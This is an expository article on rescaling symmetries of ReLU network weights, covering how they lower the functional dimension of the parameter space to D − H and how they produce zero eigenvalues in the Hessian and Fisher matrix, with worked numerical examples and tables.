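# Rescaling symmetries of neural network weights and the dimension of the reduced parameter space

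## Rescaling a neuron without changing the network

A rescaling symmetry is a change to the weights of a neural network that leaves its output the same on every input. In a network with the activation function ReLU, every neuron between the input and the output has such a symmetry, because multiplying the weights going into the neuron by a positive factor and dividing the weights coming out by the same factor cancel each other. Many different lists of weights therefore describe the same function, and a network with a million weights has fewer than a million degrees of freedom. Finding out how many fewer means computing a dimension, which matters when someone uses the number of parameters to measure how much a network can do.

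In a feedforward network, each neuron takes the numbers that earlier neurons produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to the total. Output neurons usually return the total without applying σ. Neurons that are neither inputs nor outputs are called hidden neurons. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are called the parameters, but doesn't change σ. A neuron with n incoming connections has n + 1 parameters. D is the total number of parameters in the network, and H is the number of hidden neurons.

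ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function ReLU(t) = max{0, t}. It replaces a negative number by zero and leaves a positive one alone. What matters here is that it is positively homogeneous, meaning that

σ(ct) = c·σ(t) for every c > 0.

For ReLU this takes a moment to check: multiplying t by a positive number cannot change its sign, so either both sides are zero or both equal ct. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of deleting them, passes the same test. (A survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, uses a wider definition that also admits powers such as t², where the outgoing weights have to shrink by a power of c.)

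Now take one hidden neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and a weight v leading to some later neuron. Let x stand for whatever numbers reach it from earlier in the network. It contributes v·σ(w·x + b) to that later neuron. Multiply w and b by c, divide v by c, and the contribution becomes

(v/c)·σ(cw·x + cb) = (v/c)·c·σ(w·x + b) = v·σ(w·x + b).

If the rescaled neuron's outgoing weights all shrink by the same factor, every neuron it feeds receives exactly the same input from it as before, so nothing downstream changes. This argument does not depend on the network's depth, the neuron's position, or even the network having layers. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) states the symmetry for ReLU networks on any directed graph without cycles.

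With numbers, let the network be

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1)

and take c = 1/5. The incoming weights 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, the bias 1 becomes 0.2, and the outgoing weight 2 becomes 10. At the input (1, 1) the original gives 2 × 8 = 16 and the rescaled network gives 10 × 1.6 = 16. At (−1, 0) the totals inside ReLU are −2 and −0.4, and both networks return zero. The sign of c is essential. With c = −1 the network would turn into −2·ReLU(−3x₁ − 4x₂ − 1), which is zero at (1, 1).

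### Fibres and orbits

The network's D parameters together form a point θ in D-dimensional space. The parameter-to-function map, which most papers call the realization map, takes θ to the function that the network computes with those parameters. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) defines the fibre of θ as the set of all parameter settings that the map takes to the same function as θ. If the map were one-to-one, every fibre would be a single point, but rescaling alone shows that the map is far from one-to-one.

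One can rescale all hidden neurons at once, with a separate positive factor cᵢ for each hidden neuron i. A weight from hidden neuron i to hidden neuron j is outgoing for i and incoming for j, so rescaling multiplies it by cⱼ/cᵢ. The bias of neuron j is multiplied by cⱼ. If both neurons have the factor 3, the weight between them does not change. Input and output neurons get no factor, because the inputs are data and there are no later weights to undo a change to the outputs.

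These operations form a group, because two rescalings in a row equal a single rescaling by the products of their factors, and the factors 1/c undo the factors c. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) writes each element as a diagonal matrix with positive entries acting on the list of parameters. The orbit of θ, called the *scale orbit* in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), is the set of all parameters reachable from θ by rescaling. Every orbit lies inside a fibre, since rescaling never changes the function.

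The one-neuron example has four parameters, and the orbit of (3, 4, 1, 2) consists of the points (3c, 4c, c, 2/c) for c > 0, which form a curve in four-dimensional space. This orbit is also the entire fibre among networks of the form v·ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). The function equals 6x₁ + 8x₂ + 2 where the neuron is active, so any parameters that compute it must satisfy vw₁ = 6, vw₂ = 8 and vb = 2. The outgoing weight v must be positive because the function takes positive values, and choosing v fixes the other three parameters. Three numbers therefore determine this function, although the network has four parameters.

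Fibres can also be much bigger than orbits. If v = 0 in the same network, the function is zero whatever the other three parameters are, so the fibre of the zero function contains a three-dimensional space of settings, while each orbit inside that space is at most a curve. In a network with several neurons per layer, the fibre also always contains the settings obtained by reordering the neurons within a layer.

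### Dimension and the rank of the Jacobian

The dimension of a set is roughly the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying in the set, so a curve has dimension one and a surface has dimension two. For the set of functions a network can compute, the corresponding dimension is the number of independent ways the function can change when the parameters change slightly. Making this precise takes some care because a function has values at infinitely many inputs.

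The usual way around this is to take a finite set X of inputs and stack the network's outputs on X into one list, f(X; θ). The Jacobian of this list is a matrix with a row for each number in the list and a column for each parameter, and each entry is the partial derivative of that number with respect to that parameter. Its rank is the number of linearly independent columns, which is also the number of independent ways the outputs on X can respond to a small change in θ.

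A single ReLU neuron with one input, ReLU(wx + b), shows how the choice of X comes in. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, work it through. An input at which the neuron is off gives the row (0, 0), since a small nudge to w or b leaves the output at zero. An input x at which it is on gives the row (x, 1). If every input in X leaves the neuron off, the rank is 0. One active input brings it to 1 and a second, different one brings it to 2, where it stays however many more inputs one adds. A low rank on a particular X may therefore only mean that X was a poor choice, and so the definition takes the best case. The functional dimension at θ is

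dim(θ) = max over finite X of rank( ∂f(X; θ) / ∂θ ).

The functional dimension never exceeds the parameter count D, because a matrix with D columns has rank at most D. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so X can contain only inputs at which the required derivatives exist. For almost every θ, almost every input meets this condition. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, take the maximum over θ as well, which gives a single number for the architecture.

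A direction in parameter space is degenerate if moving along it does not change the function to first order. Equivalently, the Jacobian maps it to zero for every admissible X. The more independent degenerate directions there are at θ, the lower the functional dimension.

Grigsby and colleagues also have an example small enough to check by eye. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output neuron, with ReLU on the output too. That makes seven parameters, four in the hidden layer and three at the output. At one particular setting the function is

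ReLU( ReLU(2x − 5) + ReLU(−x + 4) + 1 ).

Its graph is three straight pieces with slopes −1, 1 and 2, bending at x = 2.5 and x = 4. Three slopes, the positions of the two bends and one height describe such a graph, but only five of these six numbers are free, because the middle slope is always the sum of the outer two (−1 + 2 = 1). This is because only the second hidden neuron is on in the left piece, only the first is on in the right piece, and both are on in the middle. The Jacobian also has rank five, which is the highest rank that any parameter setting of this architecture can reach.

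### Continuous and discrete symmetries

Rescaling lowers the dimension because it is continuous. The factor c can be arbitrarily close to 1, so gradually changing c from 1 moves the weights from any typical setting along a path with a definite initial direction, without changing the function.

Unlike rescaling, reordering neurons duplicates settings in parameter space without reducing its dimension. Swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with their weights and biases, leaves the function unchanged, but there is no partial swap between the two orders. The swapped setting is a separate point, usually some distance from the original. Similarly, if each point (x, y) in the plane is identified with its mirror image (−x, y), the result is a half-plane, which is still two-dimensional.

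Networks with the activation tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, have only discrete symmetries at almost every setting of the weights. Tanh is not positively homogeneous, so a general factor c does not cancel. But tanh is odd, meaning tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), so the factor c = −1 is allowed. Flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. (ReLU allows every positive factor but not −1.) With n hidden neurons in one layer, there are 2ⁿ ways to flip signs and n! ways to reorder the neurons. For ten neurons, that gives 3,715,891,200 settings for one function, but because these symmetries are discrete, they do not reduce the dimension.

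Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, make the last point rigorous. They consider tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons. This means every neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight and at least one nonzero outgoing weight, and no two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. The functions these networks compute form a smooth manifold, a set that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points, and its dimension equals the number of parameters. One step of the proof shows that the derivative of the parameter-to-function map sends no nonzero direction to zero, which means there are no degenerate directions at these settings.

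Researchers have known since the 1990s that tanh networks have so few symmetries. Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked when two networks compute the same function, and in 1992 Héctor Sussmann answered the question for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. If neither network has a redundant neuron, they compute the same function only when reordering neurons and flipping signs turns one into the other. Others soon extended the result to more activation functions. In 1993 Fefferman and Markel announced a version for any number of layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. Their version requires some conditions that a typical network meets, such as having no zero weights and having biases that differ in absolute value within each layer.

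Fefferman and Markel let the input take complex values. Tanh blows up at evenly spaced points in the complex plane, so each neuron in the first hidden layer blows up at an evenly spaced row of points. The spacing and position of these points determine the neuron's weight and bias up to sign. The points where a neuron in the next layer blows up cluster around those of the layer before, which makes it possible to recover the network layer by layer from its output alone. Fefferman and Markel asked what the weakest conditions for recovery are, and Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability*, later settled when a tanh network is determined up to sign changes.

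These theorems depend on excluding redundant neurons. If two tanh neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so weight can be shifted continuously from one to the other without changing the function. For networks with one hidden layer, Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, fully describes the fibres of parameter settings with redundant neurons and shows that any two points in the same fibre are joined by a path of straight segments within it. Such settings have measure zero, so a randomly chosen tanh network almost surely has no redundant neurons. ReLU networks with a hidden layer, by contrast, have continuous redundancy at almost every parameter setting.

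In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), Rolnick and Körding recover a ReLU network's weights from the places where its function bends. A neuron in the first hidden layer produces a bend where its total is zero, which for the example above is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1 = 0. The equation 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.2 = 0 describes the same line, so the bend determines the weights and bias only up to a common factor. If that factor is positive, the outgoing weights can cancel it, so no further observation of the output can determine it.

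Whether reordering and rescaling are the only redundancies is a harder question for ReLU than it was for tanh. In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, Phuong and Lampert constructed a network with no other redundancies for every architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before it. Other parameter settings of the same architecture can have hidden symmetries, which are changes that preserve the function but aren't combinations of reordering and rescaling. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) showed several mechanisms that produce them. Grillo and Montúfar proved that the largest functional dimension is still D − H, one less than D for each hidden neuron, in every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two.

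## Why rescaling directions lower the rank of the Jacobian

Rescaling a hidden neuron moves the parameters along a curve on which the function stays the same. The functional dimension depends only on first derivatives, so what matters is the direction in which this curve sets off. Start at a setting θ, rescale neuron i by a factor c, and call the result θ(c). At c = 1 the derivative of cw is w and the derivative of v/c is −v. The curve therefore leaves θ in a direction uᵢ with one entry per parameter:

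- θₖ, if parameter k is an incoming weight or the bias of neuron i;
- −θₖ, if parameter k is an outgoing weight of neuron i;
- 0 for every other parameter.

The function doesn't change along the curve, so f(x; θ(c)) = f(x; θ) for every input x. Differentiate both sides with respect to c at c = 1. The right side does not depend on c and gives zero, and by the chain rule the left side gives the Jacobian at x times uᵢ. Hence

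J(X; θ)·uᵢ = 0

for every finite set X of inputs at which the derivatives exist, which makes uᵢ a degenerate direction.

For the network f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1), with the parameters in the order (w₁, w₂, b, v), the direction is (3, 4, 1, −2). At an input where the neuron is on, the row of the Jacobian is

(2x₁, 2x₂, 2, 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1),

and its product with (3, 4, 1, −2) is 6x₁ + 8x₂ + 2 − 2(3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1) = 0. Where the neuron is off, the whole row is zero. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all switch the neuron on and give three linearly independent rows, so the rank reaches three. A fourth input can't raise it to four, because every row has to be orthogonal to (3, 4, 1, −2).

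A direction is "degenerate" if moving along it leaves the function unchanged to first order; the function may still change at higher orders. If the parameters move along the straight line (3 + 3t, 4 + 4t, 1 + t, 2 − 2t) instead of the curve, the function becomes (2 − 2t)(1 + t)·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1), which is 1 − t² times the original. The change is therefore of order t². It doesn't affect the rank of the Jacobian, but it does affect the curvature of the loss, which will matter below.

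The same calculation works for activations with σ(ct) = cᵖσ(t), such as t² with p = 2, except that the outgoing entry of the rescaling direction becomes −p times the outgoing weight. Dong and Cheng (2026) carry out this calculation for networks with one hidden layer and no biases in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*.

### When the directions are independent

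There are H of these directions, one for each hidden neuron, but they only remove H dimensions if they are linearly independent. Suppose some combination a₁u₁ + … + a_H u_H is zero. Each nonzero parameter then gives one equation for the coefficients:

- a nonzero bias of neuron i, or a nonzero weight from an input to neuron i, gives aᵢ = 0;
- a nonzero weight from neuron i to an output gives aᵢ = 0 as well;
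- a nonzero weight from neuron i to neuron j appears with a minus sign in uᵢ and a plus sign in uⱼ, and gives aᵢ = aⱼ.

We can sort the hidden neurons into groups, putting two neurons in the same group if a chain of nonzero weights links them, whichever way the weights point. If a linear combination of the rescaling directions equals zero, its coefficients are equal within each group. They are all zero if any neuron in the group has a nonzero bias or a nonzero weight to an input or output. If no neuron in the group has one, the coefficients can all be 1, so the group's directions add up to zero. The H directions are therefore independent exactly when every group has such a nonzero parameter, and each group without one reduces the number of independent directions by one.

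A small example shows why the condition has to be about groups of neurons. The network has one input, two hidden layers with one neuron each, and one output. The weight between the two hidden neurons is 5, and everything else is zero. The first neuron's direction has −5 in the place of that weight, the second neuron's has +5, and both have zeros elsewhere. Both directions are nonzero, but they sum to zero because rescaling both neurons by the same factor leaves the 5 unchanged.

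In *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025) derive the same directions from quantities that stay constant in an idealised form of training. The quantity for each hidden neuron is the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights minus the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias. Its gradient is −2uᵢ. They state in a lemma that these gradients are independent wherever each of them is nonzero, but the example with the 5 shows that this condition is slightly too weak. Their later results are unaffected because they apply the lemma where every parameter is nonzero, or where at most one is zero and the architecture has enough extra connections.

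If every parameter is nonzero, the group condition holds in a layered network, because following incoming weights backwards from any hidden neuron leads to an input. The set of parameter settings with at least one zero has measure zero, so the H directions are independent for almost every θ.

### The upper bound

Grigsby and colleagues turn this into a theorem about fully connected ReLU networks. If the layers have widths n₀, n₁, …, nₘ, from the inputs to the outputs, then

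dim(θ) ≤ n₀n₁ + n₁n₂ + … + nₘ₋₁nₘ + nₘ

at every ordinary θ. A setting is ordinary if there is at least one input near which the output depends smoothly on the parameters and the input together. Almost all settings are. One that isn't is the single neuron ReLU(wx + b) with w = b = 0. At x = 1, raising w increases the output and lowering w leaves it at zero, so the derivative doesn't exist, and every other input has a similar problem.

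The right side of the inequality counts all the weights and the nₘ output biases. What it leaves out is one bias per hidden neuron, so it equals D − H. (The hidden biases are no more redundant than the incoming weights. The count merely comes out as if someone had deleted them.)

The first step of the proof is to find the dimension of an orbit. The rescalings form a group of dimension H, because each rescaling has H independent positive factors. By the orbit–stabiliser theorem, the dimension of the orbit of θ is the dimension of the group minus the dimension of the stabiliser, which consists of the rescalings that leave θ unchanged. A rescaling belongs to the stabiliser if cᵢ = 1 for every neuron i with a nonzero bias or a nonzero weight to an input or output, and cᵢ = cⱼ for every nonzero weight between hidden neurons i and j. These are the equations from the independence argument with 1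 in place of 0. When every group of neurons touches an input, a bias or an output, the stabiliser contains only the identity, and the orbit has dimension H. Its tangent space at θ, the set of initial directions of paths that start at θ and stay in the orbit, is the span of u₁, …, u_H.

By the rank–nullity theorem, the rank of a matrix plus the dimension of its kernel, the set of vectors it sends to zero, equals its number of columns. For any admissible X, the Jacobian has D columns and its kernel contains u₁, …, u_H, so the kernel has dimension at least H and the rank is at most D − H. This bound does not depend on X, so it also holds for the functional dimension.

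At the exceptional settings, some group of neurons is cut off and the orbit has fewer than H dimensions. The rank is still at most D − H there, even though rescaling supplies fewer degenerate directions. Suppose the Jacobian at such a θ had rank r greater than D − H for some X. It would then contain an r × r block with nonzero determinant. The entries of the block are polynomials in the parameters near θ, so the determinant would stay nonzero at all settings close enough to θ. But making every zero parameter slightly nonzero gives a setting arbitrarily close to θ at which the bound is already known to hold, a contradiction.

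The rescaling directions lower the rank by at least H. The drop may be larger, because the kernel may also contain directions unrelated to rescaling. Dong and Cheng call a setting regular if, among other things, its kernel contains no such directions. For regular settings the drop is therefore exactly H by definition, and the main task is to find out which settings are regular.

For example, one common network for classifying handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixel images has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and 10 outputs.

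| Parameters | Number |
|---|---|
| Weights from inputs to hidden neurons | 784 × 100 = 78,400 |
| Hidden biases | 100 |
| Weights from hidden neurons to outputs | 100 × 10 = 1,000 |
| Output biases | 10 |
| Total, D | 79,510 |
| Hidden neurons, H | 100 |
| Upper bound, D − H | 79,410 |

The correction is about an eighth of one percent. A hidden neuron with n incoming connections adds n + 1 parameters, and rescaling removes one dimension, so the proportional loss is greater in narrow networks than in wide ones. The network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output loses two of its seven dimensions, which is why the rank of its Jacobian could not exceed five.

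The Jacobian of the 784–100–10 architecture reaches rank 79,410 at some parameter settings, by the theorem of Grillo and Montúfar. This requires a set X of at least 7,941 inputs, because each input adds only ten rows to the Jacobian, one per output.

### The gradient and the Hessian of the loss

The training loss L(θ) is usually an average, over the training examples, of a penalty for the difference between the network's output and the correct answer. It depends on the parameters only through the function, so it is constant along every orbit. Differentiating L(θ(c)) = L(θ) at c = 1 gives

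∇L · uᵢ = 0,

which says that the gradient is orthogonal to every rescaling direction. Written out for one neuron, the sum of θₖ·∂L/∂θₖ over its incoming weights and bias equals the same sum over its outgoing weights. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this as one case of a general rule for symmetries of the loss. It holds at every point of training at which the derivatives exist, whatever the dataset and the penalty.

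We can check this numerically for the one-neuron network, using a single training example with input (1, 1) and correct answer 10, and the loss ½(f − 10)². The network's output is 16, and the gradient of the loss is 6·(2, 2, 2, 8) = (12, 12, 12, 48). Its dot product with the rescaling direction (3, 4, 1, −2) is 36 + 48 + 12 − 96 = 0.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the loss curves around θ. (It is ∇²L here, since H is the number of hidden neurons.) Write uᵢ = Aᵢθ, where Aᵢ is the diagonal matrix with 1 for each incoming weight and the bias of neuron i, −1 for each outgoing weight and 0 elsewhere. This matrix generates the rescaling, in the sense that θ(c) differs from θ by (c − 1)Aᵢθ to first order. The equation ∇L · Aᵢθ = 0 holds at all nearby settings as well, so one can differentiate it with respect to θ. Both factors depend on θ, and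 the product rule gives

∇²L·uᵢ + Aᵢᵀ∇L = 0, or ∇²L·uᵢ = −Aᵢᵀ∇L.

At a critical point the gradient is zero, so the right side is zero and the Hessian maps uᵢ to zero. If the H directions are independent there, the Hessian has at least H zero eigenvalues, or at least 100 for the 784–100–10 network.

Away from critical points, the right side usually isn't zero. In the example it is (−12, −12, −12, 48), and its dot product with (3, 4, 1, −2) gives a curvature of −192 along the rescaling direction. The curvature is negative because moving along the straight line from before multiplies the output by 1 − t², which brings it from 16 closer to the correct answer of 10. If the correct answer were 22, the curvature would be +192, because shrinking the output would increase the error. If the correct answer were 16, the curvature would be zero.

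*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) illustrates the same effect with a simpler function, (x² + y² − 1)², which does not change when the plane rotates around the origin. Its minima form the unit circle. At (1, 0) the direction of rotation is vertical, and the second derivative in that direction is zero. At (2, 0) the direction is still vertical, but the second derivative is 12, because a straight vertical step leaves the circle of radius 2 and moves outwards, where the function is larger. The origin is also a critical point, but the Hessian has no zero eigenvalue there. This is possible because rotation doesn't move the origin and so supplies no direction. For networks, this is why the count at critical points requires the directions to be independent.

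Away from critical points, ∇²L·uᵢ can be nonzero, but it is never longer than the gradient, because multiplying by Aᵢᵀ only flips the signs of some entries of the gradient and sets others to zero. Since the Hessian is symmetric, it must then have an eigenvalue whose absolute value is at most the gradient's length divided by the length of uᵢ. Near the end of training, when the gradient is small, this eigenvalue is often close to zero, though seldom exactly zero.

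### The Fisher matrix

The Hessian of the loss splits into two parts. For a single training example with penalty ℓ and outputs f₁, f₂, …, it is

∇²L = JᵀBJ + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂fₖ)·∇²fₖ,

where J is the Jacobian of the outputs and B is the matrix of second derivatives of the penalty with respect to the outputs. For the whole training set one averages over the examples. The first part is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. With squared error, or with the cross-entropy penalty that is usual for classification, it equals the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's predictions change when the parameters change slightly.

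Since Juᵢ = 0, JᵀBJuᵢ = 0 too. This holds even where the gradient is nonzero, so the Fisher matrix has at least H zero eigenvalues at almost every parameter setting, before, during and after training. The curvature of −192 in the example came entirely from the second part of the Hessian, which contains the factor ∂ℓ/∂f = 16 − 10 = 6. If the network fits every training example exactly under squared error, this factor is zero for every example, and the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix.

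Classifiers have some zero eigenvalues that don't come from rescaling. They usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which ignores any constant added to all outputs at once. One can therefore add the same number to all the weights leaving a given hidden neuron, or to all the output biases, without changing the probabilities. For the 784–100–10 network this gives 101 more directions, and typically at least 201 zero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. As Kunin and colleagues show, the Hessian also sends these shift directions to zero, and it does so even away from critical points. The direction of a shift is the same at every θ, so the product rule produces no second term. (The functional dimension stays as it was if one counts the outputs before softmax as the network's function.)

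Trained networks have far more near-zero Hessian eigenvalues than these symmetries can account for. To find the source of the others, Kühn and Rosenow tracked the eigenvalues while gradually turning a linear network into a ReLU network. The network had 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons, 3 outputs and no biases, for a total of 460 weights. Its task was to reproduce the outputs of a second network with the same architecture and random weights. They computed the Hessian at the point where the two networks have equal weights, so the loss is zero. The activation was a leaky ReLU with slope 1 − ε for negative inputs, which is linear at ε = 0 and an ordinary ReLU at ε = 1.

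In the linear network, inserting any invertible 20 × 20 matrix after the first layer and its inverse before the second leaves the function unchanged. These matrices give 400 independent directions, and the Hessian has exactly 400 zero eigenvalues. The diagonal matrices give the 20 rescaling directions. As ε grew, the 20 eigenvalues for the rescaling directions stayed at zero, while the other 380 rose, almost all in proportion to ε². At ε = 1, 63 eigenvalues were large, 377 were small but nonzero, and 20 were exactly zero.

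The same thing seems to happen in a network trained on real images. Kühn and Rosenow trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, after rescaling the inputs so that 100 directions in the data carried most of the variation. They compared the ReLU network's Hessian with the Fisher matrix of a linear network with the same weights, which predicts 900 directions of high curvature. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 leading eigenvectors of the ReLU network had almost no overlap with the directions in which the linear network is flat, whereas a random vector would have an overlap of about 0.998. They could compute only the first 5,000 eigenvectors, but these covered about 95 percent of the 900 directions, so the roughly 400,000 remaining eigenvectors must lie almost entirely among the linear network's flat directions.

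Rescaling accounts for only 256 directions in that ReLU network, one for each hidden neuron. Most of the other near-zero eigenvalues belong to directions along which the network's function changes very slightly. Counting the small eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian would therefore vastly overestimate the number of dimensions that rescaling removes.

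## Separating each neuron's scale from its other parameters

Since rescaling never changes the function, it makes sense to choose coordinates in which each neuron's scale has an axis to itself, and then delete those axes. For a single neuron this takes one division. In the network f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1), let s = 3 be the size of the first incoming weight. Dividing the incoming weights and the bias by s and multiplying the outgoing weight by s gives

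f(x) = 6·ReLU(x₁ + (4/3)x₂ + 1/3).

The same works for any v·ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) with w₁ > 0. Set s = w₁, r = w₂/w₁, q = b/w₁ and a = w₁v. The network then computes

f(x) = a·ReLU(x₁ + rx₂ + q).

The scale s does not appear in this formula. The change of coordinates is invertible, with w₁ = s, w₂ = sr, b = sq and v = a/s. Changing s with r, q and a fixed moves the parameters along their orbit. At s = 3, the derivative of (s, sr, sq, a/s) with respect to s is (1, 4/3, 1/3, −2/3), which is a third of the rescaling direction (3, 4, 1, −2).

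At an input where the neuron is on, the row of the Jacobian in the coordinates (s, r, q, a) is

(0, ax₂, a, x₁ + rx₂ + q).

In the original coordinates, the four columns were all nonzero but linearly dependent. In the new coordinates, the column for s is zero at every input, so we can remove it. The other three columns are linearly independent, so the rank is still three.

### The encoding for a whole layer

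Grigsby and colleagues use these coordinates in a lemma about putting a new first layer in front of an existing network. The new layer has n₀ inputs and n₁ neurons, and hence n₁(n₀ + 1) parameters. Each of its neurons must have at least one nonzero entry among its incoming weights and bias. The encoding then works as follows:

1. For each new neuron i, choose a nonzero entry and record its absolute value sᵢ.
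2. Divide all of the neuron's incoming weights and its bias by sᵢ. The chosen entry becomes +1 or −1, so there is no need to store it.
3. Multiply the neuron's outgoing weights by sᵢ.
4. Leave all other parameters as they are.

A negative entry has to become −1 because a positive factor can't change its sign. The encoding therefore applies only in a neighbourhood of the starting point where the chosen entries keep their signs, but that is enough to compute derivatives.

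The new list contains n₁ scales, n₀n₁ other entries of the first layer and all the later parameters, so it is as long as the old one. The encoding is invertible and smooth in both directions. By the chain rule, the Jacobian in the new coordinates is the old Jacobian times an invertible D × D matrix, and such a multiplication doesn't change the rank. The n₁ columns for the scales are zero. The n₀n₁ columns for the other entries of the first layer can add at most one each to the rank. The remaining columns are those of the Jacobian of the existing network, evaluated at whatever the new layer passes on to it. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the existing network receives no negative inputs, and the lemma concludes that

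dim(whole network) ≤ n₀n₁ + dim₊(existing network),

where dim₊ is the functional dimension if X may contain only inputs with positive coordinates.

One can then encode the second layer in the same way, measuring its scales after step 3 has changed its incoming weights, and continue up to the last hidden layer. Each hidden layer loses one coordinate per neuron, and the output layer loses none. This leaves exactly D − H coordinates, which gives the same upper bound as the orbit–stabiliser theorem.

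### Seven parameters and five numbers

The network with one input, two hidden neurons and a ReLU output neuron, whose Jacobian has rank at most five, shows what the reduced coordinates mean. Written out, it is

f(x) = ReLU( v₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + g ).

Grigsby and colleagues consider parameter settings where b₂ is negative and the other six parameters are positive. The output ReLU then has no effect, because its input is always positive. The graph is flat at height g until x = −b₁/w₁, has slope v₁w₁ from there to x = −b₂/w₂, and has slope v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ after that. The two bend points, the two nonzero slopes and the height g therefore determine the function.

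These five numbers are the reduced coordinates in a slightly different form. Let the first neuron have w₁ = 2, b₁ = 4 and v₁ = 3, let the second have w₂ = 5, b₂ = −10 and v₂ = 1, and let g = 7. Dividing out the scales 2 and 5 gives

f(x) = ReLU( 6·ReLU(x + 2) + 5·ReLU(x − 2) + 7 ).

The remaining coordinates are q₁ = 2, a₁ = 6, q₂ = −2, a₂ = 5 and g = 7. The graph bends at −q₁ = −2 and −q₂ = 2, its slopes after these bends are a₁ = 6 and a₁ + a₂ = 11, and its offset is g = 7. At x = 3 both forms give 30 + 5 + 7 = 42. The graph does not determine the scales, which were 2 and 5.

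Five inputs are enough to check that none of the five coordinates is redundant. The entries below are the derivatives of the output with respect to each coordinate.

| Input x | q₁ | a₁ | q₂ | a₂ | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The determinant is 6 × 5 = 30, so the rows are linearly independent and the rank is five. With the two zero columns for the scales, this accounts for all seven parameters. Near this setting the fibre is two-dimensional, and the two scales are coordinates on it. The same architecture has other settings at which the functional dimension is only two.

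### Three ways to fix the scale

Deleting the scales amounts to choosing one representative from each orbit, and setting an incoming weight to ±1 is only one way of choosing. Another is to give the incoming weights length one, and a third is to make the incoming and outgoing weights equally long. For the one-neuron network the three rules pick these points on the orbit of (3, 4, 1, 2), leaving the bias out of the lengths:

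| Rule | Factor c | (w₁, w₂, b, v) | Sum of squared weights, without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | (3, 4, 1, 2) | 29 |
| First weight equal to 1 | 1/3 | (1, 1.33, 0.33, 6) | 38.8 |
| Incoming length 1 | 1/5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0.2, 10) | 101 |
| Equal lengths | 0.632 | (1.90, 2.53, 0.63, 3.16) | 20 |

Fixing one weight is the easiest rule to differentiate, but it fails when the chosen weight reaches zero. If w₁ were 0.001 instead of 3, the normalised neuron would have incoming weights 1 and 4,000, and at w₁ = 0 the rule would divide by zero. A different entry must then be fixed. A neuron with n incoming weights and a bias has n + 1 entries, each with two possible signs, so 2(n + 1) versions of the rule cover every neuron whose incoming weights and bias aren't all zero. An outgoing weight can be fixed instead. In *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres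 and Bachoc (2022) hold each hidden neuron's largest outgoing weight by size constant, which is safe as long as the neuron has a nonzero outgoing weight. They prove that the other parameters then serve as local coordinates on a smooth manifold, which they build from products of weights along paths.

**Unit incoming length.** A single formula covers both signs and every choice of entry. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for ReLU networks on any directed graph without cycles. It processes each hidden neuron after those that feed it. At each neuron, it divides the vector of incoming weights and bias by its length and multiplies the outgoing weights by that length. One pass is enough because the outgoing weights it changes lead to neurons it has not yet processed.

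If the length is zero, the algorithm also sets the neuron's outgoing weights to zero. This doesn't change the network's function, because the neuron always outputs zero, but it is not a rescaling and usually moves the parameters to a different orbit. The algorithm is also discontinuous at zero length. For example, neurons with no bias and incoming weights (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are almost identical, but normalising them gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither problem arises when only the outgoing weights are zero.

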